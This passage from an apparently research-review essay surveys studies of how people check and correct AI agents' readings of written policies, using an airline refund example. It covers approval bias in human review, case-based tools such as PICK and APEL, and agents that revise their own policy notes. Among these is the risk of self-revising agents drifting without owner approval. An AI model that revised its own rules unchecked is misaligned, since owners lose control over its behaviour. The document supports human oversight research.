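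Both studies predate current AI models, but they measured how people read rules, which newer models don't change. They used a specialised notation and an artificial game, which are less familiar than a refund policy. Approving an agent's restatement of a refund policy is still a similar task, because the owner has to think of a customer for whom a reasonable-sounding sentence would produce an unacceptable result.

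### Why approval bias is dangerous

Approval bias, the tendency to accept what is on the screen whether or not it is right, matters more than the opposite tendency. If an airline's policy manager rejects a sound interpretation, somebody looks at it again and the airline loses a little time. But if the manager approves a misreading, the check ends and the agent applies the misreading to customers. Colleagues who might have questioned it may not, because they can see that the manager has signed it off.

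Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an agent has misread ten of a policy's 100 clauses. The table compares three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Sound readings approved | Misreadings caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Usually approves | 86 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 89% |
| Looks for faults | 72 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 81% |

The reviewer with the lowest accuracy is by far the most useful to the airline, if someone has time to recheck the 18 sound readings that this reviewer rejected. A test of a display should therefore report separate figures for how many misreadings people catch and how many sound readings they approve.

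Approval bias could become a bigger problem as agents improve. A manager who has correctly approved 50 interpretations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who similarly knew that an AI model was usually, but not always, right. In the first of two experiments, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly. Each question had two possible answers, and half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both. In the second experiment, people researched the model's longer answers online, and some had guidance from the model on how to check its claims.

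Neither reading arguments for both answers nor doing online research improved people's accuracy overall. Reading the arguments did help on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones that matter for catching a misreading. Online research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

These results support showing an owner two rival readings instead of asking them to approve one. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest that people should choose which of several rules is right.

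A policy owner does have one advantage over these participants. The airline's manager, for example, knows what the airline wants, which the agent can only infer. Recchia and colleagues chose questions for the first experiment that people without specialist knowledge would find hard, so participants often had little to check the model's answer against. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. The manager's knowledge helps only if it is relevant to the question the display raises. It would help answer "May this customer change the flight?" but might not help answer "Is this formula correct?"

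### Choosing a rule by judging cases

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that lets people choose between formal rules without reading them, and reports three trials. Two of the team, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, had earlier worked on Margrave, the tool for comparing access policies.

The process has five steps.

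1. The user describes a rule in ordinary words.
2. A language model writes several formal versions, typically about four. These are the candidates.
3. The tool computes two concrete cases on which the remaining candidates disagree.
4. The user accepts or rejects each case, or marks it as unsure.
5. The tool updates the votes for every candidate and returns to step 3, until one candidate or none is left.

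The voting rule treats acceptance and rejection differently. If the user accepts a case, each candidate that allows it gets a vote in favour and each candidate that forbids it gets a vote against. If the user rejects a case, each candidate that allows it gets a vote against, but those that forbid it get no vote. A candidate drops out after two votes against, and it needs at least one vote in favour to win. Without this requirement, a candidate could win just because the user had rejected everything else. An "unsure" answer doesn't count either way.

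In Prasad and colleagues' sample run, a user wants a pattern that recognises Unix file paths, such as `/a/a`. The language model has written four candidates. The table shows the running vote totals after each answer, with votes in favour listed first.

| Candidate | `/a/a` accepted | `../a/` accepted | `/a` accepted | `//` rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 (out) |
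| Candidate 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 (out) | 1, 2 |
| Candidate 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 (out) | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Candidate 4 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

After four simple answers from the user, only candidate 4 is left. The tool keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates because one may return if the user changes an earlier answer.

PICK eliminates a candidate only after two votes against it, because people make mistakes. In early tests, a single vote was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate, including the right one. Any wrong answer counts against the correct candidate. If a person judges eight cases and has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, but the chance of two or more is only about 19%. TiCoder lacks this protection because it discards a candidate program after one conflicting answer.

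If the user's answers rule out every candidate, the user may have misjudged some cases, the language model may not have written a correct candidate, or the user may not have a consistent rule in mind. The user can then revise the description, and the tool applies all the earlier answers to the new candidates.

For the airline's manager, the candidates could be readings of the ban on flight changes, and the cases could be customers like Dana, who bought basic economy and upgraded a month later. The tool would show the manager a customer who had used the upgrade route, so the manager wouldn't have to spot that route in a page of rules but would still have to judge the case correctly.

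### Trials with patterns and access rules

Prasad and colleagues recruited participants online, with 50 people in each group. The first trial used regular expressions, compact patterns that describe permitted strings of characters, such as valid times of day. The second used access policies, such as one that controls who may view and grade students' assignments.

Both trials had three groups. One group chose a candidate from a list without help, and could also answer that none was correct. The other two groups judged cases with PICK, one with the list visible and one without it. The table shows how many people in each group reached the right answer. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from unaided choice.

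| Task | Unaided choice | Cases, list visible | Cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | **60%** | **72%** |
| Pattern: times of day | 62% | 66% | **84%** |
| Pattern: calendar dates | 26% | **70%** | **66%** |
| Pattern: names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access: accounting records | 40% | **66%** | **70%** |
| Access: student grades | 46% | **68%** | 66% |
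| Access: servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People did better on every task when they judged cases than when they chose unaided, but only eight of the 14 differences are significant, a few of them narrowly. Also showing them the candidates made no significant difference. People who judge good cases may therefore not need to see the formal rule, which is encouraging for policy owners who can't read one.

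The description of the first pattern allowed words of two or more letters, with a *b* in every even position. The most common mistake was to pick a pattern that matched only words of even length, as 19 of the 50 people who chose unaided did. That pattern looks right until someone tests it on a case such as a three-letter word, which PICK can do automatically.

The task on calendar dates most resembles the situation of an owner who has to recognise that an agent's interpretation is flawed, because all four candidates were wrong and participants didn't know this. Of the 50 people who chose unaided, 32 selected a wrong pattern, 13 correctly answered that none was right and five were unsure. Experience didn't prevent mistakes, as none of the 13 people in the unaided group who regularly used such patterns got both this task and the one with *a* and *b* right.

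Mistaken answers may also explain some of PICK's correct results on dates. Someone who makes several mistakes tends to eliminate every candidate, which was the right outcome here. In the access trial, where a correct candidate always existed, people who judged cases were two to four times as likely to end up with no candidate as people who chose unaided.

Ending up with no policy is still better for an organisation than choosing a wrong one, because an administrator without a policy knows there is more work to do. Most people who failed unaided on the access tasks chose a policy that resembled the right one but wrongly allowed or refused some requests. An administrator who installed such a policy might not notice the errors for months.

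The access trial also used the rules most like a company's. One case might be a teaching assistant who is also a student and wants to grade a submitted assignment. Such a request stays short however long the policy is, so a longer policy need not make it harder to judge. But the trial used deliberately short policies, and Prasad and colleagues prepared the cases in advance because their program needed a few seconds to compute each one.

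### A trial with temporal logic

The third trial tested whether beginners using PICK could match people trained in linear temporal logic, which is related to the notation used in the capture-the-flag studies. Fifty participants received three descriptions of coloured lights on an instrument panel. In one description, whenever the red light shines, the blue light shines at that moment or later.

The candidates were formulas, some of them wrong, that trained people had written in two earlier studies. One wrong formula for the red and blue lights checks the condition only at the first moment. A beginner can see the error by following the lights through a sequence in which red is off at first and comes on later, but blue never comes on. The formula permits this sequence, although the description rules it out.

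The beginners chose the right formula in 84 of 150 attempts, or 56%. The trained people in the earlier studies succeeded in 43% and 44% of theirs. Most of the beginners' advantage came from one of the three tasks, and the differences on the other two were not significant.

This comparison favours the beginners, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the beginners chose from candidates that always included the right one. The beginners also had some relevant background. Prasad and colleagues accepted only people with some programming experience in all three trials, and in this one participants also had to be familiar with basic logic. The result shows that people can often select a rule in a notation they haven't learned, though 44% of the attempts failed.

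Participants who found the right formula needed a median of 8 cases with three candidate formulas, 16 with seven and 14 with nine. For a policy owner, that is about as much work per requirement as judging twelve test cases. An owner could save most of this work by examining only the clauses where plausible readings differ.

### Judging answers from a small database

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar study of database queries, which are instructions for looking up information. The participants were 11 non-programmers, all university students who had not studied computer science and did not know SQL, the language of the queries. They worked on 240 questions, such as which pupils have both a cat and a dog. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, proposed several queries for each question.

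Their tool, APEL, then searches for a tiny database on which the proposed queries return different answers. The pets example shows how this can expose an error that even experts overlook. One query lists the first names of pupils with cats and of pupils with dogs, and returns the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither pupil has both. A student who knows no SQL can see that Alice should not be in the answer.

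APEL doesn't discard a query after a fixed number of conflicting answers. It keeps a probability for each query and updates it with Bayes' rule:

new probability of a query ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the query is right

Suppose Codex's proposals give query A a probability of 60% and query B 40%, and people choose the right answer 80% of the time. If a student picks the answer that fits B, the new probability of B is

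(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

If a second student independently gives an answer that also fits B, the probability rises to about 91%. One mistaken answer therefore makes the right query less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The students' individual answers were right 72% of the time. APEL combined these answers and selected the correct query for 75% of the questions, compared with 59% for Codex alone. The database experts who originally wrote queries for these questions were also right 75% of the time. An average of 2.5 students examined each question. The databases contained about eight records on average, so no one had to search through much data.

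Zhong and colleagues established the correct queries by using APEL themselves and revising 61 of the experts' 240 queries. This may favour APEL somewhat, because its cases helped set the standard. One of the people responsible for the original dataset agreed with the corrections. For 12% of the questions, none of the proposed queries was correct, so even perfect answers from the students couldn't have raised the score above 88%.

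Some questions had no clear answer. One asked how many friends Kyle has, but the database contained two pupils named Kyle. Some students spent a long time guessing what such questions meant. APEL let people report a problem in a text field but didn't use these reports to select a query. An airline manager facing a similar ambiguity in the airline's own policy would have the authority to settle it.

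### Comparing rules for a smart home

Trigger-action rules are another way for people without programming skills to control a machine. A typical rule is "if Alice falls asleep while it is night, then lock the front door." After editing their rules, users often need to know whether the rules still do what they want, just as a policy owner does after changing a clause.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compare two sets of rules in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences*. The first relocks the front door if someone unlocks it while Alice is asleep and it is night. The second has separate rules for when Alice is asleep and for when it is night. The two texts look much alike, but under the first, the door can stay unlocked during Alice's afternoon nap.

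One study randomly assigned 107 people to one of five displays and gave each person six tasks. In each task, participants had to decide which sets of rules met a stated goal.

| Display | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Plain rules | One set of rules at a time |
| Marked text | Two sets side by side, with changed words highlighted |
| Flowcharts of outcomes | Situations in which the sets lead to different results |
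| Questions about outcomes | A form in which to choose the desired result in each situation |
| Properties | Statements about what always or never happens |

On the two tasks with short rule sets, the new displays had no advantage over text, and on the easiest task people who saw plain rules did better than those who saw properties. On each of the three tasks with long, interacting rules, people gave significantly more correct answers with at least one of the outcome displays than with either text display. On a sixth task, which had 27 sets of rules to compare, the new displays had no significant benefit over text.

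The study supports showing an owner what would happen differently, rather than only highlighting changed words, when a policy is long enough for its clauses to interact. But participants solved an average of only 2.9 of the six tasks across all the displays, and 56% of them had some technical background. They were no more confident with the displays that made them more accurate, so an owner's confidence may be a poor measure of whether a display is working.

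For some rule sets, the program found no properties to list and showed an empty display. Some participants thought the program was broken, and a few concluded that the two sets must be the same. A policy owner could similarly take a report with no distinguishing cases as proof that the agent has understood the policy, when the program might only have found nothing to compare.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, watched 30 people repair faulty rules in a simulated home, such as one that opened the blinds when it was dark outside. Ten people worked without help. The other 20 used one of two tools that proposed repairs, based either on mistakes the users had marked or on times they had manually reversed the home's actions. Everyone attempted five repairs, giving 50 sessions without a tool and 100 with one.

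People who used the tool for marking mistakes did significantly better than the unaided group on three of the five repairs, and people who used the other tool did significantly better on one. In 21 sessions without a tool, people were confused about the meaning of "if", "while" and "then", and all 21 failed. Many people who had the same confusion but used a tool still chose a correct repair.

However, in 10 of the 100 sessions with a tool, participants rejected every correct repair it offered. One of them believed that adding a "while" condition would make the blinds open more often, when it would have restricted them. The tools could also show what would have happened in the past with a repair in place. A policy owner would need a similar display, but participants consulted this one in only nine of the 100 sessions, even though the interviewers had introduced it in advance.

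People with tools also misread words or labels more often. Zhang and colleagues recorded 28 and 18 instances in the two groups with tools, compared with one in the unaided group. Some people read "above" as "below", or mistook the brightness in the office for the brightness outside. The researchers suspect that people read less accurately when they haven't written the rule themselves. If so, policy owners could misread an agent's restatement more easily than its fluent wording suggests, because they are reading about a familiar policy in sentences they didn't write.

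The largest of these studies also had the fewest technical participants. *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 447 smart home device users, about 83% of whom had no computing experience. One group expressed goals by filling in blanks in fixed sentences. Using "I always/never want …", 98% correctly stated that the windows should be closed when it rains, but nobody correctly expressed a limit on the temperature at night using "Whenever … make sure that …". Those two results involve different goals, but even for the same goal, some sentence forms worked far better than others.

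Another group learned about patterns in rules that can cause trouble, such as two rules that keep triggering each other, and then had to find a pattern among four sets of rules. On the first attempt, success ranged from 30% to 83% across the patterns, compared with 25% for guessing. Success also varied between examples of the same pattern. In one set of examples, 81% found the rules that triggered each other, but only 47% did in the next. A single successful demonstration of a display is therefore weak evidence of how well people will do on a different clause.

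McCall and colleagues also tested whether more detailed feedback helped people repair a faulty rule. Some participants learned only which rule was at fault, others also saw the state of the home when the fault occurred, and a third group saw the full sequence of events. The differences between the groups were not significant. Success varied more by task, with only 53% repairing a rule about temperature, compared with 80% and 84% for the other two tasks.

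Many participants didn't object to the patterns that researchers consider faults. Even when two rules had opposite effects, such as locking and unlocking a door at the same moment, only 41% said they would always want to avoid the combination. A program can point out an unusual consequence, but the owner has to decide whether it is a mistake.

### What a policy owner does differently

None of the studies reported here tests whether policy owners can spot when an agent has misread their own rules. Participants compared a formula, a query or a set of household rules with a description or goal that someone else had supplied. Owners checking their own rules could do better or worse than these participants.

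A policy owner can draw on more than a written description. Participants in the PICK trials had to work out what a researcher meant by a valid date, and they may have made some of their errors because they misunderstood the description. The airline's manager can consider the airline's purpose, remember past disputes and recognise an absurd refund at once. The manager also has a stronger reason to pay attention than someone earning a few dollars for half an hour.

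However, the researchers had fixed the answers to the participants' tasks in advance. A manager may never have considered whether a customer who upgrades a minute before changing a flight should be treated like one who upgraded last month. The manager's first verdict may then be a guess, and might be different next week. Prasad and colleagues deliberately left unclear descriptions out of their trials, so the results don't show how well the method works when owners are still deciding what they want. Owners may also read their own meaning into an agent's restatement because they already know what it is supposed to say.

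The rules in these studies were also all far shorter than a 100-page handbook. Case-based displays could handle long rules better than written displays, since each case stays short, but someone who judges hundreds of cases will get tired. Some of the students who used APEL found the work boring and said they wouldn't want to do it again.

The most important difference is that an agent that has only the written policy may decide the same case differently on the next run. PICK's candidates are formulas, so when someone accepts a case, the tool can calculate exactly which candidates agree, and the winning formula will always give the same verdict on that case. The manager could correctly approve or reject the agent's verdict on the screen without learning what the agent will do with the next customer. The studies therefore support the fourth premise only where the display already shows the agent's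 behaviour accurately.

The studies also leave open whether the manager should see the agent's verdict before giving their own. PICK shows only the case, so there is no verdict to approve by default. In the TiCoder trial, judging a proposed answer seemed easier than supplying one. If the agent is usually right, showing its verdict would save effort but might also encourage the approval bias that Siu and colleagues observed.

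A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask the owners of a real refund policy to decide a set of cases without seeing what the agent had decided. Some time later, the same owners would review displays of the agent's interpretation, some accurate and some with misreadings the researchers had planted. The researchers would use the owners' earlier decisions as the answer key and count the misreadings the owners missed and the sound readings they rejected. The researchers could also ask about a few of the cases twice to see how often the owners gave different answers.

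## Turning a spotted misreading into changed behaviour

Suppose the airline's policy manager reviews the case of the customer who upgrades a basic economy ticket and asks to change the flight a minute later, and decides that the agent should refuse. The agent will keep allowing the change until someone alters its instructions, tools or notes. The fifth premise of the argument for displays is that such a correction takes effect before harm occurs.

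### Five repairs

The manager has five main ways to correct the agent.

| Repair | In the airline example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the clause | "Customers may not upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change its flights." | The agent has to interpret the new words too |
| Attach the decided case | The customer who upgraded a minute ago, with the verdict "forbid" and the reason | The agent has to judge which new cases are similar |
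| Tell the agent how to interpret | "Follow the purpose of each rule as well as its wording." | The instruction affects every other clause |
| Enforce the rule in the tool | The booking tool rejects flight changes within 24 hours of an upgrade | A programmer's time, and a crude test of the customer's purpose |
| Have the agent ask | The agent transfers flight changes on upgraded tickets to a member of staff | Staff time, and a delay for the customer |

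Rewriting the clause is quick and needs no programmer. Anthropic's testers stopped the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 by rewording the policy to state its aim. But the wording "in order to" makes the verdict depend on the customer's purpose, which the customer can choose not to reveal.

A decided case leaves the agent less to interpret, because the manager has already given the verdict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares written rules for AI with American law, where courts have to follow earlier rulings and so have fewer readings to choose from. The agent still has to judge whether a customer who upgraded yesterday, or one who upgraded to business class, is similar enough to the customer in the case.

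Judges also rely on general principles of interpretation, such as keeping to the text of a law or following its purpose. If the manager told the agent to follow the purpose of each rule, that would probably close the upgrade route. But it could also change how the agent applies another clause, leading it to compensate customers who complain about a delay but keep their booking, since the certificate is presumably meant to make up for the delay.

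A check in the booking tool works no matter how the agent interprets the rule. But the tool only has the time of the upgrade, not the reason for it. A 24-hour limit would block someone who upgraded this morning for legroom and had a family emergency this afternoon, and it would let through anyone willing to wait a day.

Having the agent ask works only if it recognises that it should. In Cao's audit, GPT-5 and Mistral's model treated the upgrade route as permitted, so they would have had no reason to ask. The manager should therefore give the agent a concrete condition for asking, such as any request to change flights on a ticket the customer bought as basic economy and later upgraded.

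The manager can combine these repairs by starting to transfer such requests to staff the same day, then replacing the transfers with new wording once someone has tested it. Without the transfers, the agent would keep applying the misreading to more customers while the new wording is being drafted. Better wording does not prevent execution slips, such as the one in which Yue's agent apparently lost a clear instruction.

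### Writing rules while watching the model

People who write rules without seeing their effect have to guess what it will be. For *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 workshops in which nine mental health experts helped OpenAI draft rules for answering users' questions about mental health. The experts had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't check whether a rule worked. One of them worried that a rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

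The researchers then built PolicyPad, which puts a shared document next to a model that follows it. Each expert can rerun sample conversations under the current draft. A group can also edit one of the model's answers together, and the tool then proposes a rule that would produce the edited answer.

Twenty-two experts in mental health and law, working in eight groups, used PolicyPad for one task and a simpler version for another. Of the statements they wrote with PolicyPad, 51.9% added something new to published policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, compared with 18.2% for the simpler version. But experts from other groups rated the two sets of policies about equally, so the new rules may not have made the policies better. Both versions let the experts test a model, so the comparison doesn't show what seeing the model's behaviour adds.

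In *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024), 12 AI safety experts at Apple used a tool that displays a model's answers as points on a map, with similar answers close together. An expert defines a concept, such as "contains a threat", sees which cases a language model assigns to it, and uses the concept in an if-then rule. In one-hour sessions on summaries of emails and text messages, the experts wrote 24 rules and drew on 43 concepts. Some rules made exceptions to blanket bans. For example, one expert decided that the model should pass on violent threats with a warning, because the recipient needs to know about them.

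Most of the experts said writing rules was easier than in their normal work, but the study had no control condition and did not measure whether the rules were better. In a separate test of ten concepts, the tool found 99% of the cases that belonged to a concept, but about a third of the cases it assigned to a concept did not belong. A rule that looks right in if-then form can therefore apply to many cases its author didn't have in mind.

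*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for ordinary users who want a plan, such as a schedule for the week. The tool extracts rules from the user's request, translates them into temporal logic and back into English, and asks the user to confirm each one or request a new translation. A program then checks the AI's plan against the confirmed rules. Twelve people tried the full tool and three reduced versions. They rated the full tool significantly higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than a version without any checking, but the study has no independent measure of the plans' quality.

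The users' behaviour is more informative. In one reduced version of the tool, they could not review and correct the translated rules. Five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the tool had mistranslated their requests and they couldn't fix the errors.

Of these four studies, only Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, compared a model's verdicts with its authors' own judgements of the same cases. Their 16 participants, who had some knowledge of AI, wrote instructions for a model that moderates online comments. The tool works in a cycle:

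1. A language model writes comments that the current instructions are likely to handle badly.
2. The author marks a wrong verdict and gives a reason.
3. The tool writes three similar comments, and the author judges them to see whether the reason applies more widely.
4. The tool proposes new instructions, which the author can accept, edit or reject.
5. The tool adds these comments to the test set and reruns the whole set.

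Each participant used this tool for one task and a plain editor for another. With the plain editor, they had to invent their own test comments. After each task, they judged 20 real comments by their own standards, and the researchers compared these judgements with the model's. The F1 score, which is 1 if the model flags exactly the comments the participant would flag, averaged 0.69 with the tool and 0.56 with the plain editor. With the plain editor, four of the 16 participants ended up with instructions that changed none of the model's verdicts on the 20 comments.

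Participants also reported more confidence and satisfaction with the tool. The difference in scores is better evidence, but it comes from a small group who spent at most ten minutes on each task. They judged the 20 comments after writing their instructions, and doing so may have changed their standards as well as the model's behaviour.

In a simulation with invented moderators whose standards never changed, one repair cycle raised the model's accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2%. When Lee and Kahng left out the reasons and the similar comments, accuracy rose only to 42.8%. In a longer run, accuracy levelled off at about 59% after eight cycles, which left many wrong verdicts on a set of comments that included many borderline cases.

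### Rewording a rule until interpreters agree

Where a misreading comes from unclear text, the owner could let a program search for clearer words. He and colleagues built such a program and judged each wording by how much a panel of interpreters disagreed about it. Their measure is Shannon entropy. If a share p of the interpreters find that an answer complies with the rule, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

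Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. In a panel of 12, one dissenter gives an entropy of 0.41 and three give 0.81. For clear yes-or-no verdicts, entropy ranks cases in the same order as the measure d that Dong and colleagues use.

The panel consisted of one language model with 12 different instructions on how to interpret rules, adapted from principles that American judges use. A smaller model proposed new wordings for a rule. In one version of the program, it wrote ten candidates per round, and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy on difficult cases. In another, the researchers trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement and for staying close to the original text:

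reward = (1 − β) × (1 − average entropy) + β × similarity to the original

The number β sets how much the similarity counts. He and his colleagues tried the program on five rules from Anthropic's published principles for its models, chosen because the panel disagreed about them most. They then measured the average entropy on 5,000 real chatbot conversations that the program had not used.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Best revision |
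|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and related rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by between 72% and 95%, but three of the five revisions turned a duty into a prohibition. For example, the original rule requires the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision requires only that it not "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe clearly complies with the revision, but it is debatable whether it complies with the original. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the revised rules requiring less.

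Seven people checked the revisions for changes in meaning, and most found no substantial change in the five in the table. Even so, He and colleagues discuss the rule on torture as a shift in meaning, although their text and their list of results differ on which version came first.

They also acknowledge that agreement among interpreters doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. In the airline example, "only the current class of the ticket counts" and "only the class first bought counts" would both end the disagreement about upgraded tickets, but the program can't determine which one the manager wants.

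In another experiment, the researchers kept the rules unchanged and gave the interpreters instructions for reading them. This time, a panel of five different models judged five rules under each of the 12 instructions and under none. Without an instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest for all five rules. But the best instruction differed from rule to rule. Many instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about acting solely for humanity's benefit. A manager who adds a general instruction should therefore test it on each important clause.

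### Notes that the agent revises itself

PolicyBank changes the agent's notes on the policy and leaves the policy text alone. Each note covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling a flight with insurance. It states when the note applies, what the agent must verify, who is eligible and what to do, and it records how the intended rule differs from the text. During a conversation, the agent looks up notes as new subjects come up. After each task, a second model reads the transcript and the developer's feedback. It then adds a note, revises one or leaves them all unchanged.

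Choi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of policy gap:

- The text gives examples that the agent takes for a complete list, such as health and weather as reasons for cancelling an insured flight.
- The text omits an exception. The airline's policy forbids changing a flight's destination, but the benchmark's answer key allows a switch between two New York airports.
- The text makes one thing depend on another when the owner considers them separate, such as compensation for a delay and a change of booking.

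To test whether a correction carries over to new cases, the researchers wrote three follow-up tasks for each of ten tasks with a gap. One simplifies the original task, one involves a different customer or booking, and one adds complications such as a second request. The agent receives them right after the original task. The table shows how Google's Gemini 3 Pro did on the airline's follow-up tasks.

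| What the agent has to go on | Success in one attempt | Success in all of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The policy only | 1% | 0% |
| Notes revised after "pass" or "fail" | 31% | 0% |
| Notes revised after "pass" or "fail" with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| A clarification written by the researchers | 90% | 87% |

The researchers call the last row a human oracle. On single attempts, the notes closed (74 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 82%, of the gap between the bare policy and the oracle. On the stricter measure of four successes in four attempts, they closed only 48 / 87, or 55%. That measure matters more to an airline that wants to treat all its customers alike. Claude Opus 4.5 also improved, from 30% to 72% on single attempts, and neither model did worse on the benchmark's original airline tasks, also on single attempts.

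A clear sentence from someone who knows the answer therefore still worked best. Choi and colleagues reply that the hard part is finding the faulty clause, which their system does automatically. The results, like Lee and Kahng's simulation, also show the value of explanations, so a manager who rejects a verdict should write down why.

Because the follow-up tasks come immediately after the original and concern the same gap, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a correction lasts. All four gaps in the experiment also make the agent too strict, so the follow-up tasks don't test whether the notes can make up for a policy text that leaves the agent too lenient. The manager needs the notes to do this in order to close the upgrade route.

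### Repairs that break other cases

A correction that fixes one case can cause a mistake in another. Choi and colleagues give an example involving the note on insured cancellations. At first the agent refused a customer whose reason was neither health nor weather, although the answer key allowed the cancellation. After feedback, the second model broadened the note. The agent then passed the follow-up tasks, but it also cancelled a flight for a later customer who wasn't entitled to it. Another round of feedback limited the note to unforeseen reasons. The new mistake was caught only because a task that exposed it happened to come up while a developer was still checking the results.

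The manager can check for such damage by keeping the cases they have already decided and rerunning them after each repair. Suppose the manager has decided the four cases below and is considering three sentences to add to the policy. Verdicts in bold contradict the manager's.

| Case and the manager's verdict | "Tickets bought as basic economy cannot be changed in any way." | "Flights on tickets bought as basic economy cannot be changed, even after an upgrade." | "Customers may not upgrade a basic economy ticket in order to change its flights." |
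|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy ticket, change the flight: forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |
| Basic economy ticket, move to economy on the same flight: permit | **forbid** | permit | permit |
| Upgraded last month for legroom, change the flight: permit | **forbid** | **forbid** | permit |
| Upgraded a minute ago in order to change the flight: forbid | forbid | forbid | forbid |

All three sentences fix the last case, so a manager who tested only that case could choose any of them. The table gives a competent reader's verdicts, but the agent may interpret the sentences differently, so someone has to run it on all four cases.

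The tool by Lee and Kahng reruns its whole test set after every revision, and PICK similarly applies a user's earlier answers to new candidate rules. Because an agent's verdicts can vary by chance, the tester should run each case several times before and after each revision.

A growing collection of cases also takes longer to review. One participant in the moderation study wanted to hide the cases where nothing had changed, and a manager could likewise look only at verdicts that differ from before. It also helps to keep some decided cases from whoever rewrites the rule, since a wording adjusted until every known case passes may still fail on new ones. If the manager changes their mind about a case, the old decision has to be removed from the collection, or a correct repair will appear to fail.

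### Who approves a revision

An agent that revises its own interpretation could gradually drift away from what the owner wants, even if each change looks reasonable. PolicyBank's notes are readable so that people can audit them, but Choi and colleagues describe no step in which the policy owner approves a change. The feedback comes from a developer, and the agent learns whatever that person believes the policy should be. In the experiment, it learned to compensate customers who complain about a delay and keep their booking, which would be a mistake under Sierra's later answers for the same benchmark.

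The instructions to the model that revises the notes could also make it too lenient. They list five common faults in policies, and four of these concern rules that are too restrictive or omit valid cases. This suited the benchmark, where every gap was of that type. One of the four is a restriction that conflicts with what customers expect, such as when they expect insurance to cover more than the policy says. At a real airline, a customer may expect a refund that the airline deliberately excluded.

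Even the researchers' clarifications are not entirely consistent. The shorter version extends insurance to "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", while the longer one covers any customer who states a reason. A customer who simply prefers another holiday qualifies under the longer version but probably not under the shorter one, and only the policy owner could say which is right.

Requiring the owner's approval helps only if the owner examines the change. In the PolicyPad study, the experts accepted every rule the tool proposed. One said the suggestions were useful even when they "weren't necessarily dead on", because they prompted other ideas. Accepting imprecise suggestions is harmless in a first draft, but it would be risky for a note that takes effect at once. The owner should therefore see the old note, the new note, the feedback that led to the change, and concrete cases whose verdicts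 change.

Requiring approval for every revision could defeat the purpose of an agent that learns by itself. To reduce the work, the airline could require approval only when a revision changes a stored verdict or allows something the agent used to refuse. Some harmful revisions would still get through, because no collection of cases covers everything, but the manager would see the revisions most likely to cost the airline money.

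### Vagueness the owner wants to keep

Some rules are unclear on purpose. He et al. describe two reasons why legislators write vague laws. People who disagree can support the same text if each expects their own reading to prevail, and broad wording leaves room for circumstances that nobody has foreseen. An airline's rule that staff may waive a fee "in exceptional circumstances" might be vague for either reason.

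A program that rewrites rules to reduce disagreement would treat this clause as faulty. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for people who value ambiguity. But handing the clause to an agent also changes it, even if the words stay the same. It becomes a fixed rule that nobody chose if the agent reads it consistently, and otherwise similar customers get different answers by chance. Human staff can be inconsistent too, but they can ask a supervisor, who can also notice an odd decision before it becomes a pattern.

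The manager can keep the vague wording but set limits on it. For example, the manager could decide that a death in the family is exceptional and a missed train is not, and have the agent transfer the cases in between to staff. The display would then need "transfer" as a third verdict.

Tools that accept only two answers make it difficult to correct a misreading. One participant in Lee and Kahng's study struggled to mark the model's verdicts on borderline comments as correct or incorrect. VeriPlan has sliders that set how strictly each rule applies, but a lower setting only makes the program less likely to check the rule. That doesn't help a manager who wants staff to weigh the circumstances. Four of the 12 users also did not understand what the sliders' percentages did.

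### Several owners who disagree

A large airline rarely has just one policy owner. The customer service department might want to let people change flights after an upgrade, while the revenue department wants to stop them. If both add their decisions to the same collection of cases, no wording of the policy can satisfy every case.

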